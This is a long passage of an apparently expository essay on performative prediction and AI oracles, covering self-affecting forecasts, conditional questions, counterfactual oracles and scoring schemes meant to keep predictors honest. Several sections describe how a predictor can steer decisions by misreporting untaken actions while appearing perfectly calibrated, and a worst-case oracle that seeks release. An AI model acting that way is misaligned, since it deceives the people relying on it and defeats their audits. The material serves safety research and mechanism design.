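All of this assumes that the answer does not affect the event. When it does, a threshold question can have no accurate answer, as in the earlier epidemic example. Suppose bank supervisors ask whether the risk of a run is above 15%. If the answer is "yes", they lend the bank money and the risk falls to 5%. If it is "no", they do nothing and the risk is 30%. Either answer would be wrong. If they had instead asked for a probability p and lent in proportion to it, so that the risk became 30% − p/2, a forecast of 20% would have been accurate.

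The payment rule still gives the predictor a reason to prefer one of the two wrong answers. With c = 0.15, "yes" has an expected payment of 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, while "no" pays nothing. The predictor therefore says "no", and the bank gets no loan despite a 30% risk of a run. Paying the predictor a bonus of 1 whenever there is no run would reverse this preference, because "yes" would then be worth 0.85 and "no" 0.70. If the answer had no influence on whether a run happened, the same bonus would not change which answer the predictor preferred.

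A sharp threshold in the asker's decisions can reward an inaccurate forecast even if the predictor is allowed to give any percentage. Suppose the supervisors rescue every bank whose forecast risk reaches 30%, and a rescue cuts the risk to 1%. One bank has a risk of 25% without a rescue. The accurate forecast of 25% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.188, but a forecast of 30% triggers the rescue and has an expected penalty of only 0.094. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting 30%, which is 29 points too high once the bank is rescued. The supervisors could soften the threshold by reading the forecast first and then drawing the threshold at random between 10% and 50%. The chance of a rescue would then rise steadily with the forecast, and L, the strength of influence, would be 0.6 instead of unlimited. However, the supervisors would sometimes have to leave a bank with a 45% risk without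 help.

One clear advantage of broad categories is that they prevent small misreports. In the earlier example with L = 0.2, the accurate forecast was 80%, but the best report under the Brier score was 90%. Suppose the predictor can say only "low", "medium" or "high", each covering a third of the scale, and everyone treats the answer as the midpoint of its range. The best answer is then "high", and the true probability is 80.7%, well inside that category.

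Broad categories can make things worse when the accurate forecast is near the boundary between two of them. If the boundary between "medium" and "high" is 66.7% and the accurate forecast is 65%, saying "medium" leads to a true probability of 62%, and saying "high" leads to 68.7%. Either answer would therefore be accurate, whereas only one would be if the predictor could give any percentage. The predictor says "high" because its Brier penalty is lower (0.237, compared with 0.250 for "medium"), and this makes the event more likely.

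### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a measurement of how much accuracy is lost through such broad wording.

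The researchers used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. The volunteers made them between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. A division into two categories corresponds to phrases such as "we assess", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the verbal scales that American intelligence analysts use. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

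| Forecasters | 2 categories | 3 categories | 7 equal categories | 7 categories, narrower at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% (22%) | 12% (7%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 15% (10%) | 6% (4%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 49% (30%) | 18% (11%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562% (142%) | 236% (55%) | 40% (10%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

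Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, had large losses because rounding can greatly increase the penalty for forecasts near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of 2% has an expected penalty of 0.0196. Rounding that forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, adds 0.0529 and nearly quadruples the penalty. Rounding it to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, adds about 13%. Rounding it to about 3%, as on the scale with narrow end categories, adds less than 1%. Rounding a forecast near 50% adds little to the penalty on any of the seven-category scales.

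For rare disasters, the position of the lowest boundary matters more than the number of categories. Friedman similarly told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

Rounding sometimes improves forecasts. In Friedman and colleagues' study, rounding the whole group's forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal categories improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many of these forecasters were overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts away from 0 and 100%. But it made superforecasters' scores much worse in the same categories. Anyone who rounds an AI forecaster's answers therefore needs to know whether its extreme forecasts are accurate.

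The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal categories that caused no detectable median loss. This number averaged 6.1 across questions and 11.3 across superforecasters. Eleven categories have a capacity of about 3.5 bits, roughly half that of a whole-number percentage. This suggests that an asker can cut an answer's capacity substantially without losing much accuracy, although the test was deliberately conservative and would miss small losses.

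The volunteers all gave percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study does not show how people forecast when they can choose only from words. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of just 76 days before the questions closed. The study's results are most useful to someone requesting a forecast that readers will use for different decisions. An insurer that will raise its fees only if a risk exceeds 20% can make that decision just as well by asking only whether the risk exceeds 20%.

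### Answers without reasons

The largest loss from short answers is the explanation. If a predictor gives only a 30% chance that a bank will fail within a year, the asker may have to wait the full year to find out, and then has only one result to judge the predictor by. If the predictor also reports that the bank has lent a third of its capital to one property developer, the asker can check the loan today. The check may show that the predictor is mistaken or steering, or reveal a problem the asker can fix.

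An explanation is also the part of an answer best suited to manipulation. The scoring rule covers only the probability, so the predictor can choose reasons for their effect on the reader without hurting its score. Even a selection of true facts can be very misleading. Giving up explanations makes sense under Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case assumption about the predictor. Giving them up looks much worse for an ordinary forecasting model, because its mistakes are a more immediate danger than its ability to persuade, and mistakes are harder to find when the answer is only a number.

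As a compromise between a one-bit answer and a page of text, the asker could list 32 possible reasons, such as "large loans to one borrower" or "falling deposits", and have the predictor choose one along with one of seven probability categories. That makes 224 possible answers, or about 7.8 bits, which is few enough for a person to review in advance. The chosen reason gives the asker something to check, but the list can contain only reasons the asker has already thought of, so the predictor could not report a new kind of risk.

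## Questions conditional on an action or on the answer going unread

Even when a predictor can give only short answers, readers can react to them and change the event being predicted. A conditional question specifies the reaction in advance. For example, someone worried about an epidemic can ask how likely widespread infections are if officials impose social distancing and if they do not. Alternatively, the asker can ask what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Conditioning on an action can make an accurate forecast possible where none was before, but it also gives the predictor a new incentive to answer falsely. That incentive disappears if the question is conditional on the answer going unread, but the forecast then describes a situation the asker is usually not in.

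### Fixing the response in the question

In the earlier epidemic example, no forecast was accurate because officials imposed distancing whenever the forecast was high. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives less extreme numbers for the same kind of problem. If we apply them to the epidemic, the probability of widespread infections is 80% without distancing and 25% with it, and officials impose distancing if the forecast is above 50%. The true probability is then 25% after any forecast above 50% and 80% after any other, so again no forecast is accurate. A predictor that maximises its Brier score reports exactly 50%, the highest forecast that does not trigger distancing. It scores no better than someone who forecasts a coin toss at 50%, and officials do nothing about an epidemic that has an 80% chance of spreading.

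Two conditional questions avoid this problem. The accurate answers are 25% if officials impose distancing and 80% if they do not, and both stay accurate whatever the officials decide after reading them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes forecasts in this form. It gives a separate range of future temperatures for each emissions scenario, so its forecasts are not made wrong if a government reads them and cuts emissions.

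Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when this is possible in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Let F be the forecast, A the action named in the question and Y the outcome, and let do(F) mean that someone publishes F. They call the outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

This means that once the action is known, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. The right-hand side is then the only accurate forecast.

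Their Theorem 1 connects this to a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For a graph G, the theorem states that

every world that fits G has an accurate forecast of Y given A ⇔ Y ⊥ F | A in G.

The right-hand side means that A separates F from Y, so every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome runs through the action. If some path goes around the action, at least one world that fits the graph has no accurate conditional forecast. Other worlds with the same graph may still have one, just as the coin whose bias shifted with the forecast had an accurate forecast of 75% without any condition. The asker can use the theorem to determine from the arrows alone when an accurate answer is guaranteed, without knowing how strongly people respond.

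In the epidemic, the forecast could affect the outcome other than through the officials' action. A newspaper headline about an 80% risk may keep people at home even if the officials do nothing, and the forecast for "no distancing" then changes the outcome it describes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. One alternative they mention, from a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, is to forecast only a short time ahead, before new health policies could have much effect. Such forecasts need no conditions, but they are little use to someone choosing a policy for the winter.

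The theorem also assumes that nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the virus is equally likely to be mild or severe, and that with distancing the probability of widespread infections is 10% for the mild strain and 40% for the severe one. After an alarming forecast, officials impose distancing in either case, so the accurate answer for "distancing" is 25%. After a reassuring forecast, they impose it only if their own doctors report the severe strain, so the accurate answer is 40%. The forecast has changed what the officials' decision reveals about the virus. (The same kind of confounding affects prices in conditional prediction markets.)

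### Actions that leave too much open

Conditioning on an action also fails to remove the forecast's influence if the action is vague. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how lunch at each nearby restaurant would turn out, without specifying the dish. The predictor can still influence what the professor orders. If it forecasts a disappointing meal, the professor may choose something cheap.

The same gap can bring back the epidemic trap. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank run is if the central bank lends the bank money. If the forecast is above 10%, officials lend $5 billion, which cuts the risk to 5%. Otherwise they lend $1 billion, which leaves it at 20%. The question has no accurate answer, even though it names an action and the officials take that action. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on this kind of response. Whenever the forecast can affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the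 condition, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij construct a world in which the forecast makes itself inaccurate through that path.

Naming the amount fixes the question, because the accurate answer is 20% for "if the central bank lends $1 billion" and 5% for "if it lends $5 billion". But officials may also have to choose among three interest rates and decide whether to announce the loan, which makes twelve questions. The asker can narrow the choice in stages. In Hudson's example, a hungry person could choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. But his proof that staged questions preserve honesty depends on competing predictors.

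A rough condition is better than none, because any division of the actions reduces the forecast's influence on the outcome, as Hudson points out. If the remaining response is smooth and weak, with L = 0.05, the earlier limit for yes-or-no questions under the Brier score keeps the error from this source below 2.5 percentage points. The loan example has a sharp threshold, so the limit does not apply there.

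### A reason to lie about the action not taken

Suppose officials read both epidemic forecasts and choose the option with the lower risk. If the predictor honestly reports a 25% chance of widespread infections with distancing and an 80% chance without it, the officials impose distancing. The asker can then score only the 25% forecast, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.1875. Without distancing, the outcome would be slightly easier to predict, and the expected penalty would be 0.16. The predictor can therefore lower its expected penalty by reporting a 90% chance with distancing. The officials then decide against distancing, so the asker scores only the 80% forecast, which is accurate, and never finds out that the 90% forecast was false.

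Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this incentive in 2010. In their example, an asker chooses between two plans whose true chances of success are 50% and 25%, and always takes the one with the higher forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij work out the example for the Brier score, written here as a negative number so that higher is better. The last row of the table adds a different lie.

| Forecast for plan A | Forecast for plan B | Plan chosen | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
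|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | B | 25% | −0.26 |

The forecaster does not raise its expected score by exaggerating plan B's chances, because the asker then carries out plan B and scores the forecast against the result. But it can understate plan A's chances without penalty, because the asker never tries plan A. Under the logarithmic rule, which Hudson uses for the same example, this lie raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

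This kind of steering is harder to detect than steering through a plain forecast. A predictor that skews a plain forecast makes errors that the asker can find by comparing many forecasts with events. Here, every forecast that the asker can check is exactly right, so an auditor would find perfect calibration even though the asker's chance of success had fallen by half.

The lie pays only in some cases, and a little algebra shows which. With the Brier score, the expected score for an accurate forecast of q is −q(1 − q), so the predictor gains from steering the asker towards the plan whose chance of success is further from one half. If the better plan has a chance q₁ and the worse one q₂, the worse plan is the more predictable one exactly when

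q₁ + q₂ < 1.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the sum is 0.75. In the epidemic example, the chances of avoiding widespread infections are 75% and 20%, so the sum is 0.95. A research funder choosing between two ambitious projects that will each probably fail should expect the problem, because their chances of success always add up to less than 1. An engineer choosing between designs that are 99% and 95% safe should not expect it, because the safer design is also the more predictable one.

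The condition can also hold when the stakes are very high. If one policy carries a 20% risk of disaster and another a 99% risk, the predictor does better if the asker chooses the second. It can bring this about just by reporting that the first policy makes disaster certain.

The same problem can arise when many people each make their own decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij describe a highway where traffic jams are hard to predict. By forecasting a terrible jam there, a predictor can send all the drivers to another road where traffic is easier to forecast. Its forecast for the second road is then accurate, and it is never penalized for the false alarm about the first.

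Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial setting that rewarded this behaviour. A simulated asker with randomly generated preferences chose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, and was more likely to choose an action if the forecast for it looked good. Training took into account how each forecast affected the asker's choice. The networks became very accurate about the actions that the asker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at about that point the asker's results stopped improving. Once a network's forecast for an action was badly wrong, training discouraged any correction that would have made the asker more likely to choose that action. Because Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training, the experiment shows the incentive's effects but not how often ordinary training would create it.

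### Why a different scoring rule does not help

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier and logarithmic rules to every symmetric scoring rule, meaning any rule whose scores do not change when the outcome labels are swapped. If there is a single predictor and the asker always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule can guarantee that the asker takes the truly best action and gets an honest forecast for it.

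When there are two outcomes and a rule scores only the forecast for the chosen action, the expected score of an accurate forecast follows a curve G that bends upwards, and by symmetry its lowest point is at one half. An accurate forecast of 25% therefore has a higher expected score than an accurate forecast of 50% under every such rule, so in their example the predictor always gains by steering the asker to plan B.

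An asker could drop the symmetry and make the score depend on which outcomes are good. Hudson is reluctant to do this because the asker would have to state preferences over every outcome, and specifying human values correctly is a well-known difficulty in AI alignment. Even an asymmetric rule cannot strictly reward honesty about actions that the asker is certain not to take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's extension of Othman and Sandholm's work shows that forecasts for those actions can affect a proper score only by changing which action the asker chooses. If the asker would reject plan A at either 5% or 10%, both forecasts lead to the same result, and the asker has no evidence for preferring one to the other.

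In the examples so far, the forecast for the chosen action has at least been accurate. Theorem 2 of Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij removes that consolation. It keeps the assumption of forecast-invariance, so accurate conditional forecasts do exist, but it allows the asker to respond to them in any way. The asker's choice may follow from the forecasts with certainty, or every action may keep some chance of being the one taken. The scoring rule must have two possible probabilities q₀ and q₁, and an inaccurate report r, for which

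S(q₀, q₀) < S(r, q₁) < S(q₁, q₁),

where S(r, q) is the expected score for reporting r when the true probability is q. This means that some events are harder to forecast than others, and that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier score meets the condition with q₀ = 50%, q₁ = 25% and r = 40%, since −0.25 < −0.21 < −0.19. Under any such rule, there is some asker for whom the best-scoring report is wrong even about the action taken.

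A common kind of approval rule has the same effect as the asker in the published proof, whose response to one exact number looks contrived. Suppose a company's board launches a new product if the forecast chance of success is at least 40%, and otherwise keeps its old one. The true chances of success are 25% for the new product and 50% for the old one. Honest forecasts lead the board to keep the old product, for an expected score of −0.25. If the predictor reports 40% for the new product, the board launches it and the expected score rises to −0.21. Because the board ignores the forecast for the old product, the predictor can change the decision only by misreporting the new product's chances. The launch then tests that false forecast, but the predictor's expected score is still higher than if it had been honest.

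Choosing at random some of the time does not solve this on its own. If the board followed its rule 90% of the time and did the opposite otherwise, the expected score would be −0.244 for honest forecasts and −0.214 for the false 40%. To restore honesty, the asker has to change how it scores the predictor as well, bring in a second predictor, or commit to a way of choosing that the scoring can take into account.

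### Answers that nobody reads

The predictor can manipulate conditional forecasts because its own answers determine which condition comes true. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle, in which a random draw made after the predictor answers determines the condition instead. Usually the asker shuts the predictor down with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", in which no person ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the predictor for accuracy.

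The reward is I × S, where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If erasures have a probability of ε, and the event has a probability of q₀ when nobody reads the forecast, a predictor that reports p can expect

ε × S(p, q₀).

The probability q₀ does not depend on p, since nobody has seen p. This removes the influence that causes problems for ordinary scores, so the best report is p = q₀ for any ε > 0.

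The predictor also gains nothing from a manipulative answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case predictor has the goal of getting its readers to release it, but its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer. They therefore allow answers of any length, whereas they limit the length for the low-bandwidth oracle. The asker can put many questions to the predictor at once and add up the scores if an erasure occurs.

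In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. A counterfactual oracle reports the risk of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. That risk has only one value, so nobody has to choose which of three outcomes to bring about. If the risk is 12%, the oracle answers 12%. Publishing that answer lowers the risk to 10.9%, so the forecast is about one point too high.

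In the epidemic example, the error would be much larger but also welcome. Suppose officials would do nothing without a forecast. The oracle then reports 80%, the officials read the report and impose distancing, and the true probability falls to 25%. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, argues that an asker who wants to identify future risks should hope for predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. But someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs the probability after the officials have acted, which this design does not provide.

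The scoring has to work without human help, which limits the questions that can be asked. The asker must specify each question fully in advance, and the automated system must be able to find out the answer and resist tampering. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. If doctors try it only after reading a favourable forecast, the erased cases contain no results to learn from.

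### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast is partly self-fulfilling, and the company then earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The predictor was a small neural network that learned only from erased answers.

After training, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on answers that people read. A company that would earn 6 without a published forecast gets a forecast of 6. After publication, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would be accurate once published. Every company likewise earns 30% more than the network predicts when its forecast is published. If all the companies come up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts settles at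 about 19, a typical error of more than 4 on profits that would average 12.5 without publication.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Anyone who uses the forecasts to pick the most profitable company will pick the right one, because multiplying every profit by 1.3 does not change the companies' ranking. If a tax office uses them to estimate revenue, its estimate will be 23% too low. The office could correct the estimate if it knew how investors respond, but then it would have less need for this design.

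The experiment illustrates what the answers mean, but it is a much weaker test of safety because the network learned by matching recorded profits and had no opportunity to seek release or to gain from influencing anyone. Rubi and Johannes point out that answering a question about a hypothetical world does not in itself make a predictor indifferent to the real one. For example, someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may choose the answer that will impress friends. The design protects the asker from a predictor that pursues the specified reward, but it does not guarantee protection from one that has come to pursue something else.

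### The cost of keeping answers hidden

Under this design, the predictor learns only from answers that the asker never gets to use. With an erasure rate of 1%, the asker has to pose about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples, which Rubi and Johannes call expensive and slow. Unlike training on past events, which is cheaper, erased answers train the predictor in the situation that matters, where it doesn't know whether anyone will read its answer.

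Holtman describes a version that never withholds an answer. The system learns a model of how the world responds to the text on its screen, then calculates the best answer for an imagined world in which the screen stays blank. Because users always see an answer, the records contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using the times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. This works only if people who got an irrelevant answer behaved like people who got none, but a regulator who expects a forecast may well react to the empty screen itself.

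More generally, the world without the forecast can be very unlike the real one. If a bank supervisor normally relies on the predictor, erasing the forecast may lead to an emergency inspection. The predictor then reports the risk of a run after an inspection, which is low, and a supervisor who reads that figure sees no need to inspect.

Rubi and Johannes consider other ways to define the missing forecast. The predictor could describe a world where it does not exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build one like it. It could describe a world where nobody can build any such system, but they doubt that this would help with some of the questions people most want to ask, such as how to delay the deployment of advanced AI. They also see no way to train a predictor on this second option, because nobody can observe what would happen in that world. A more modest option is to imagine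 that a simple system with fixed, known probabilities has answered in the predictor's place. The imagined world then stays close to the real one, and the predictor still has no influence over it.

### Asking again

Someone whose answer is erased can ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second predictor after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes expect people to do something similar anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question or breaking it into parts. The hidden answer then reaches people another way, and the predictor learns from cases in which they had in effect read its forecast.

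The fictional companies show how much damage this can do. Take the company that earns 6 in silence, and suppose that the asker repeats the question whenever the first answer disappears. With an erasure rate of 1%, the asker reads the second answer in 99% of the cases that count towards the first answer's score. If the predictor gives the same forecast x both times, that forecast is accurate when

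x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives x = 10.4. The intended answer was 6, and the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid is 10.5. One habit on the asker's part has undone almost all of the protection.

Several organisations can cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle gives an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read that forecast, but this includes the expected effects of people reading the other oracle's forecast. If the two forecasts keep adjusting to each other, they can stabilise only at a fixed point.

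The same result occurs in the bank example if two newspapers replace the two companies, because readers respond to the forecasts. If one newspaper is going to print 70%, the other's predictor calculates a risk of 71.8%. The first predictor adjusts to that, and the forecasts climb to 90%. Neither predictor gains anything from a bank run, and each answers its question honestly, but the city may end up with a 90% risk of one.

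A single random draw for all the predictors would prevent this, because every forecast on the subject would disappear at the same time. The newspapers would have to agree on the draw and on which questions count as the same, and all leave the page blank on a day when readers most wanted a forecast.

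## Ways to get honest answers about each possible action

Hiding the answers doesn't help someone who wants to read the forecasts before choosing between two policies. To stop a predictor from giving a false forecast about a policy to get it rejected, the asker can sometimes choose at random, reward the predictor based on results, score it over repeated cases, or make it compete with another predictor. All four methods are supported by proofs, but each has requirements that many askers cannot meet. The proof for competition also assumes that the predictors have the same information.

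In the earlier epidemic example, the risk of widespread infections was 25% with social distancing and 80% without it. The predictor falsely forecast 90% with distancing, which led officials to do nothing and cut its expected Brier penalty from 0.1875 to 0.16.

### Choosing at random some of the time

This lie is safe for the predictor because the officials never test it. In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proposed giving every action some chance of being the one taken and dividing the score by that chance. If the officials take action a with probability d, and s is the ordinary score for the forecast about a, the predictor receives s/d when they take a and nothing for that forecast otherwise. Its expected score for the forecast is then

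d × (s/d) = s,

whatever the value of d. The predictor's expected total is therefore the same as if the officials could try every action and score every forecast.

Suppose the officials take the option with the lower forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time.

| Forecast with distancing | Action taken | Chance | Expected penalty if taken, after dividing | Contribution to the total |
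|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (honest) | Distancing | 99% | 0.189 | 0.1875 |
| 25% (honest) | No distancing | 1% | 16 | 0.16 |
| 90% (false) | Distancing | 1% | 61 | 0.61 |
| 90% (false) | No distancing | 99% | 0.162 | 0.16 |

The honest forecast has an expected total penalty of 0.3475, and the false one 0.77. Without the division, the false forecast would still have the lower expected penalty. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the asker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions count for more when marked.

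Dividing the scores also removes another reason to lie, which arises when the asker pays experts for improving on an earlier forecast. In an example from the 2014 paper, a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast. Dividing the scores makes the expected reward for that correction the same however likely the company is to choose solar.

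No score can strictly reward honesty about an action that the asker is certain not to take. Chen and colleagues conclude that the asker must give every action some chance of being chosen, and may therefore end up taking the worst one.

A promise to sometimes choose the worse action is hard to make credible. In Chen and colleagues' example, a project manager choosing between two developers would sometimes have to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The manager already has the forecasts by then, so hiring the slower developer can only hurt the project. A predictor that expects the manager to back out can lie as before. Keeping the promise can also be dangerous. If one policy carries a 20% risk of disaster and another 99%, choosing the second 1% of the time raises the overall risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If the disaster would destroy the institution that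 does the scoring, no score multiplier can help, because nobody would be left to apply it.

Giving an action a smaller chance of being taken makes the payment for its forecast larger, because the payment is divided by that chance. Suppose a sponsor could owe up to $1,000 for the forecast about any one action before dividing, and has a budget of $50,000. Every action then needs a chance of at least 2%. With ten actions, the sponsor can take the preferred one at most 82% of the time, and with more than fifty, no rule fits the budget. Payments can also run in both directions, which is hard to track, so Wang's *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* has participants trade securities instead. When the predictor is an AI system in training, small chances also make data scarce. If an action has a chance of one in a thousand, the asker makes about a thousand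 decisions for each test of it.

The asker also has to know the chance of each action to divide by it, and few committees could say how likely they were to choose a different one. But Chen and colleagues point out that the asker can set these chances after reading the forecasts, as long as every action has a nonzero chance and the predictor expects this.

### Paying by results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choice by giving the predictor a share in the result. The predictor recommends an action, the asker always follows it, and the predictor's payment depends on the asker's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is.

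For the epidemic, the officials could sell the predictor shares that each pay $1 if there are no widespread infections. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If the predictor recommends distancing, each share is worth 75 cents, so it buys 75 shares for $28.50 and expects a profit of $27.75. If it recommends doing nothing, each share is worth only 20 cents, so it buys 20 shares and expects a profit of $1.90. The predictor therefore expects to earn more by recommending distancing, and the number of shares it buys shows the probability it assigns to success.

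This works for a yes-or-no outcome, but with more than two outcomes the asker learns less. Suppose a supervisor assigns a utility of 1 to a bank carrying on, 0.5 to a merger and 0 to a collapse. Forecasts of 60/20/20 and 65/10/25 for these outcomes both have an expected utility of 0.7. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a predictor always does best under a payment scheme by recommending the best action, then a predictor that believes the first forecast expects the same payment for reporting the second. The supervisor therefore can't use the scheme to find out whether the risk of collapse is 20% or 25%.

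Rewarding accuracy about the separate outcomes would bring back the preference for predictable actions. In one example, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. If the best action has four possible outcomes, then under a quadratic score where higher is better, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad action.

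Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show that a small reward for accuracy is safe when the actions differ enough in value. If the asker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ, the score can be

utility of the outcome + Δ × accuracy of the forecast for the chosen action,

with both utility and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the officials know only that the gap is above 0.1, and measure accuracy as one minus the Brier penalty. Honest forecasts have an expected score of 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8125 = 0.831. Steering the officials to do nothing gives 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.284. The predictor would gain 0.003 in accuracy and lose 0.55 in utility. A false forecast that left the decision unchanged would also lower its score, so honesty about the chosen action is strictly best, even with many outcomes.

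This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers every possible belief, including those under which two actions are almost equally good. If the social harms of distancing reduced its advantage to 0.002, the extra 0.003 for accuracy would reward the wrong advice. A large enough gap between the actions is easier to assume when they are very different, such as having a risky operation or not.

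The larger difficulty is stating what one values. If the officials count infections but forget about closed schools, they will reward a recommendation that ignores schools. They can wait and rate only the outcome that occurs, which is much easier than putting a value on every possible outcome in advance. But Hudson warns that an outcome may change what people value, or their ability to report it. A predictor that is rewarded more when officials say they are satisfied has an incentive to recommend whatever will make them say so. Rewarding the predictor based on outcomes also gives it a stake in what happens, which the Scientist AI programme tries hard to avoid.

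With several experts, the same theory rules out some attractive features of markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, the asker cannot let any expert profit from the failure of its project, so sceptics cannot bet against the project. The asker also cannot pay experts according to how much they changed its mind, and an expert whose information turned out to be useless would still expect to be paid.

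### Scoring repeated cases

An asker who does not want to assign values can instead remove the reward for predictability. The earlier method for plain forecasts does this by subtracting an estimate of the outcome's variance from the Brier penalty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij extend this method to conditional forecasts by applying it separately to the cases where each action was taken.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. If the predictor is honest, the unit gives the extra care and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the predictor falsely forecasts a 95% chance of death with extra care, the unit withholds that care and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

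Suppose the unit has 20 such patients and enough staff to give ten of them, chosen at random, extra care. Two of those ten die, as do nine of the other ten. Honest forecasts then have an estimated penalty of −0.018 for extra care and −0.010 without it, an average of −0.014. Replacing the 20% forecast for extra care with 95% raises the average to 0.267. Over many such groups, the penalty for honest forecasts averages exactly zero for both kinds of care, so the predictor can't lower its average penalty by moving patients from one to the other.

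If the unit withheld extra care from everyone, the false forecast would also have an expected penalty of zero, because nobody would test it. The method removes the reason to lie about untaken actions, but it gives no reason to be honest about them unless every action has some chance of being taken. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the unit to know that chance. It also works when the forecast affects the outcome other than through the action, as long as an accurate forecast exists.

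The asker now needs at least two results for every action, which rules out one-off decisions such as whether to go to war. The cases must also be independent. If ten neighbouring towns impose distancing and the epidemic spreads in all of them or none, the results don't vary between towns. The estimated uncertainty is then zero, and the predictor faces the ordinary Brier penalty, which rewards steering.

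### Making predictors compete

Hudson needs neither repeated cases nor a statement of values, but does need at least two predictors. The score is the one that makes the halving search work, a predictor's own accuracy minus its rivals' average:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, y),

where n is the number of predictors, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action, y is the outcome, and the sum runs over the rivals. The scores always add up to zero. If the officials choose an action with a more predictable outcome, everyone's forecasts become more accurate and nobody gains.

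The officials also need a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they consider only the most favourable forecast for each action and choose the action that looks best. The table shows what happens in the epidemic when both predictors honestly forecast 80% if there is no distancing.

| A's forecast with distancing | B's forecast with distancing | Officials choose | A's expected score | B's expected score |
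|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | Distancing | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 25% | Distancing | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 90% | No distancing | 0 | 0 |

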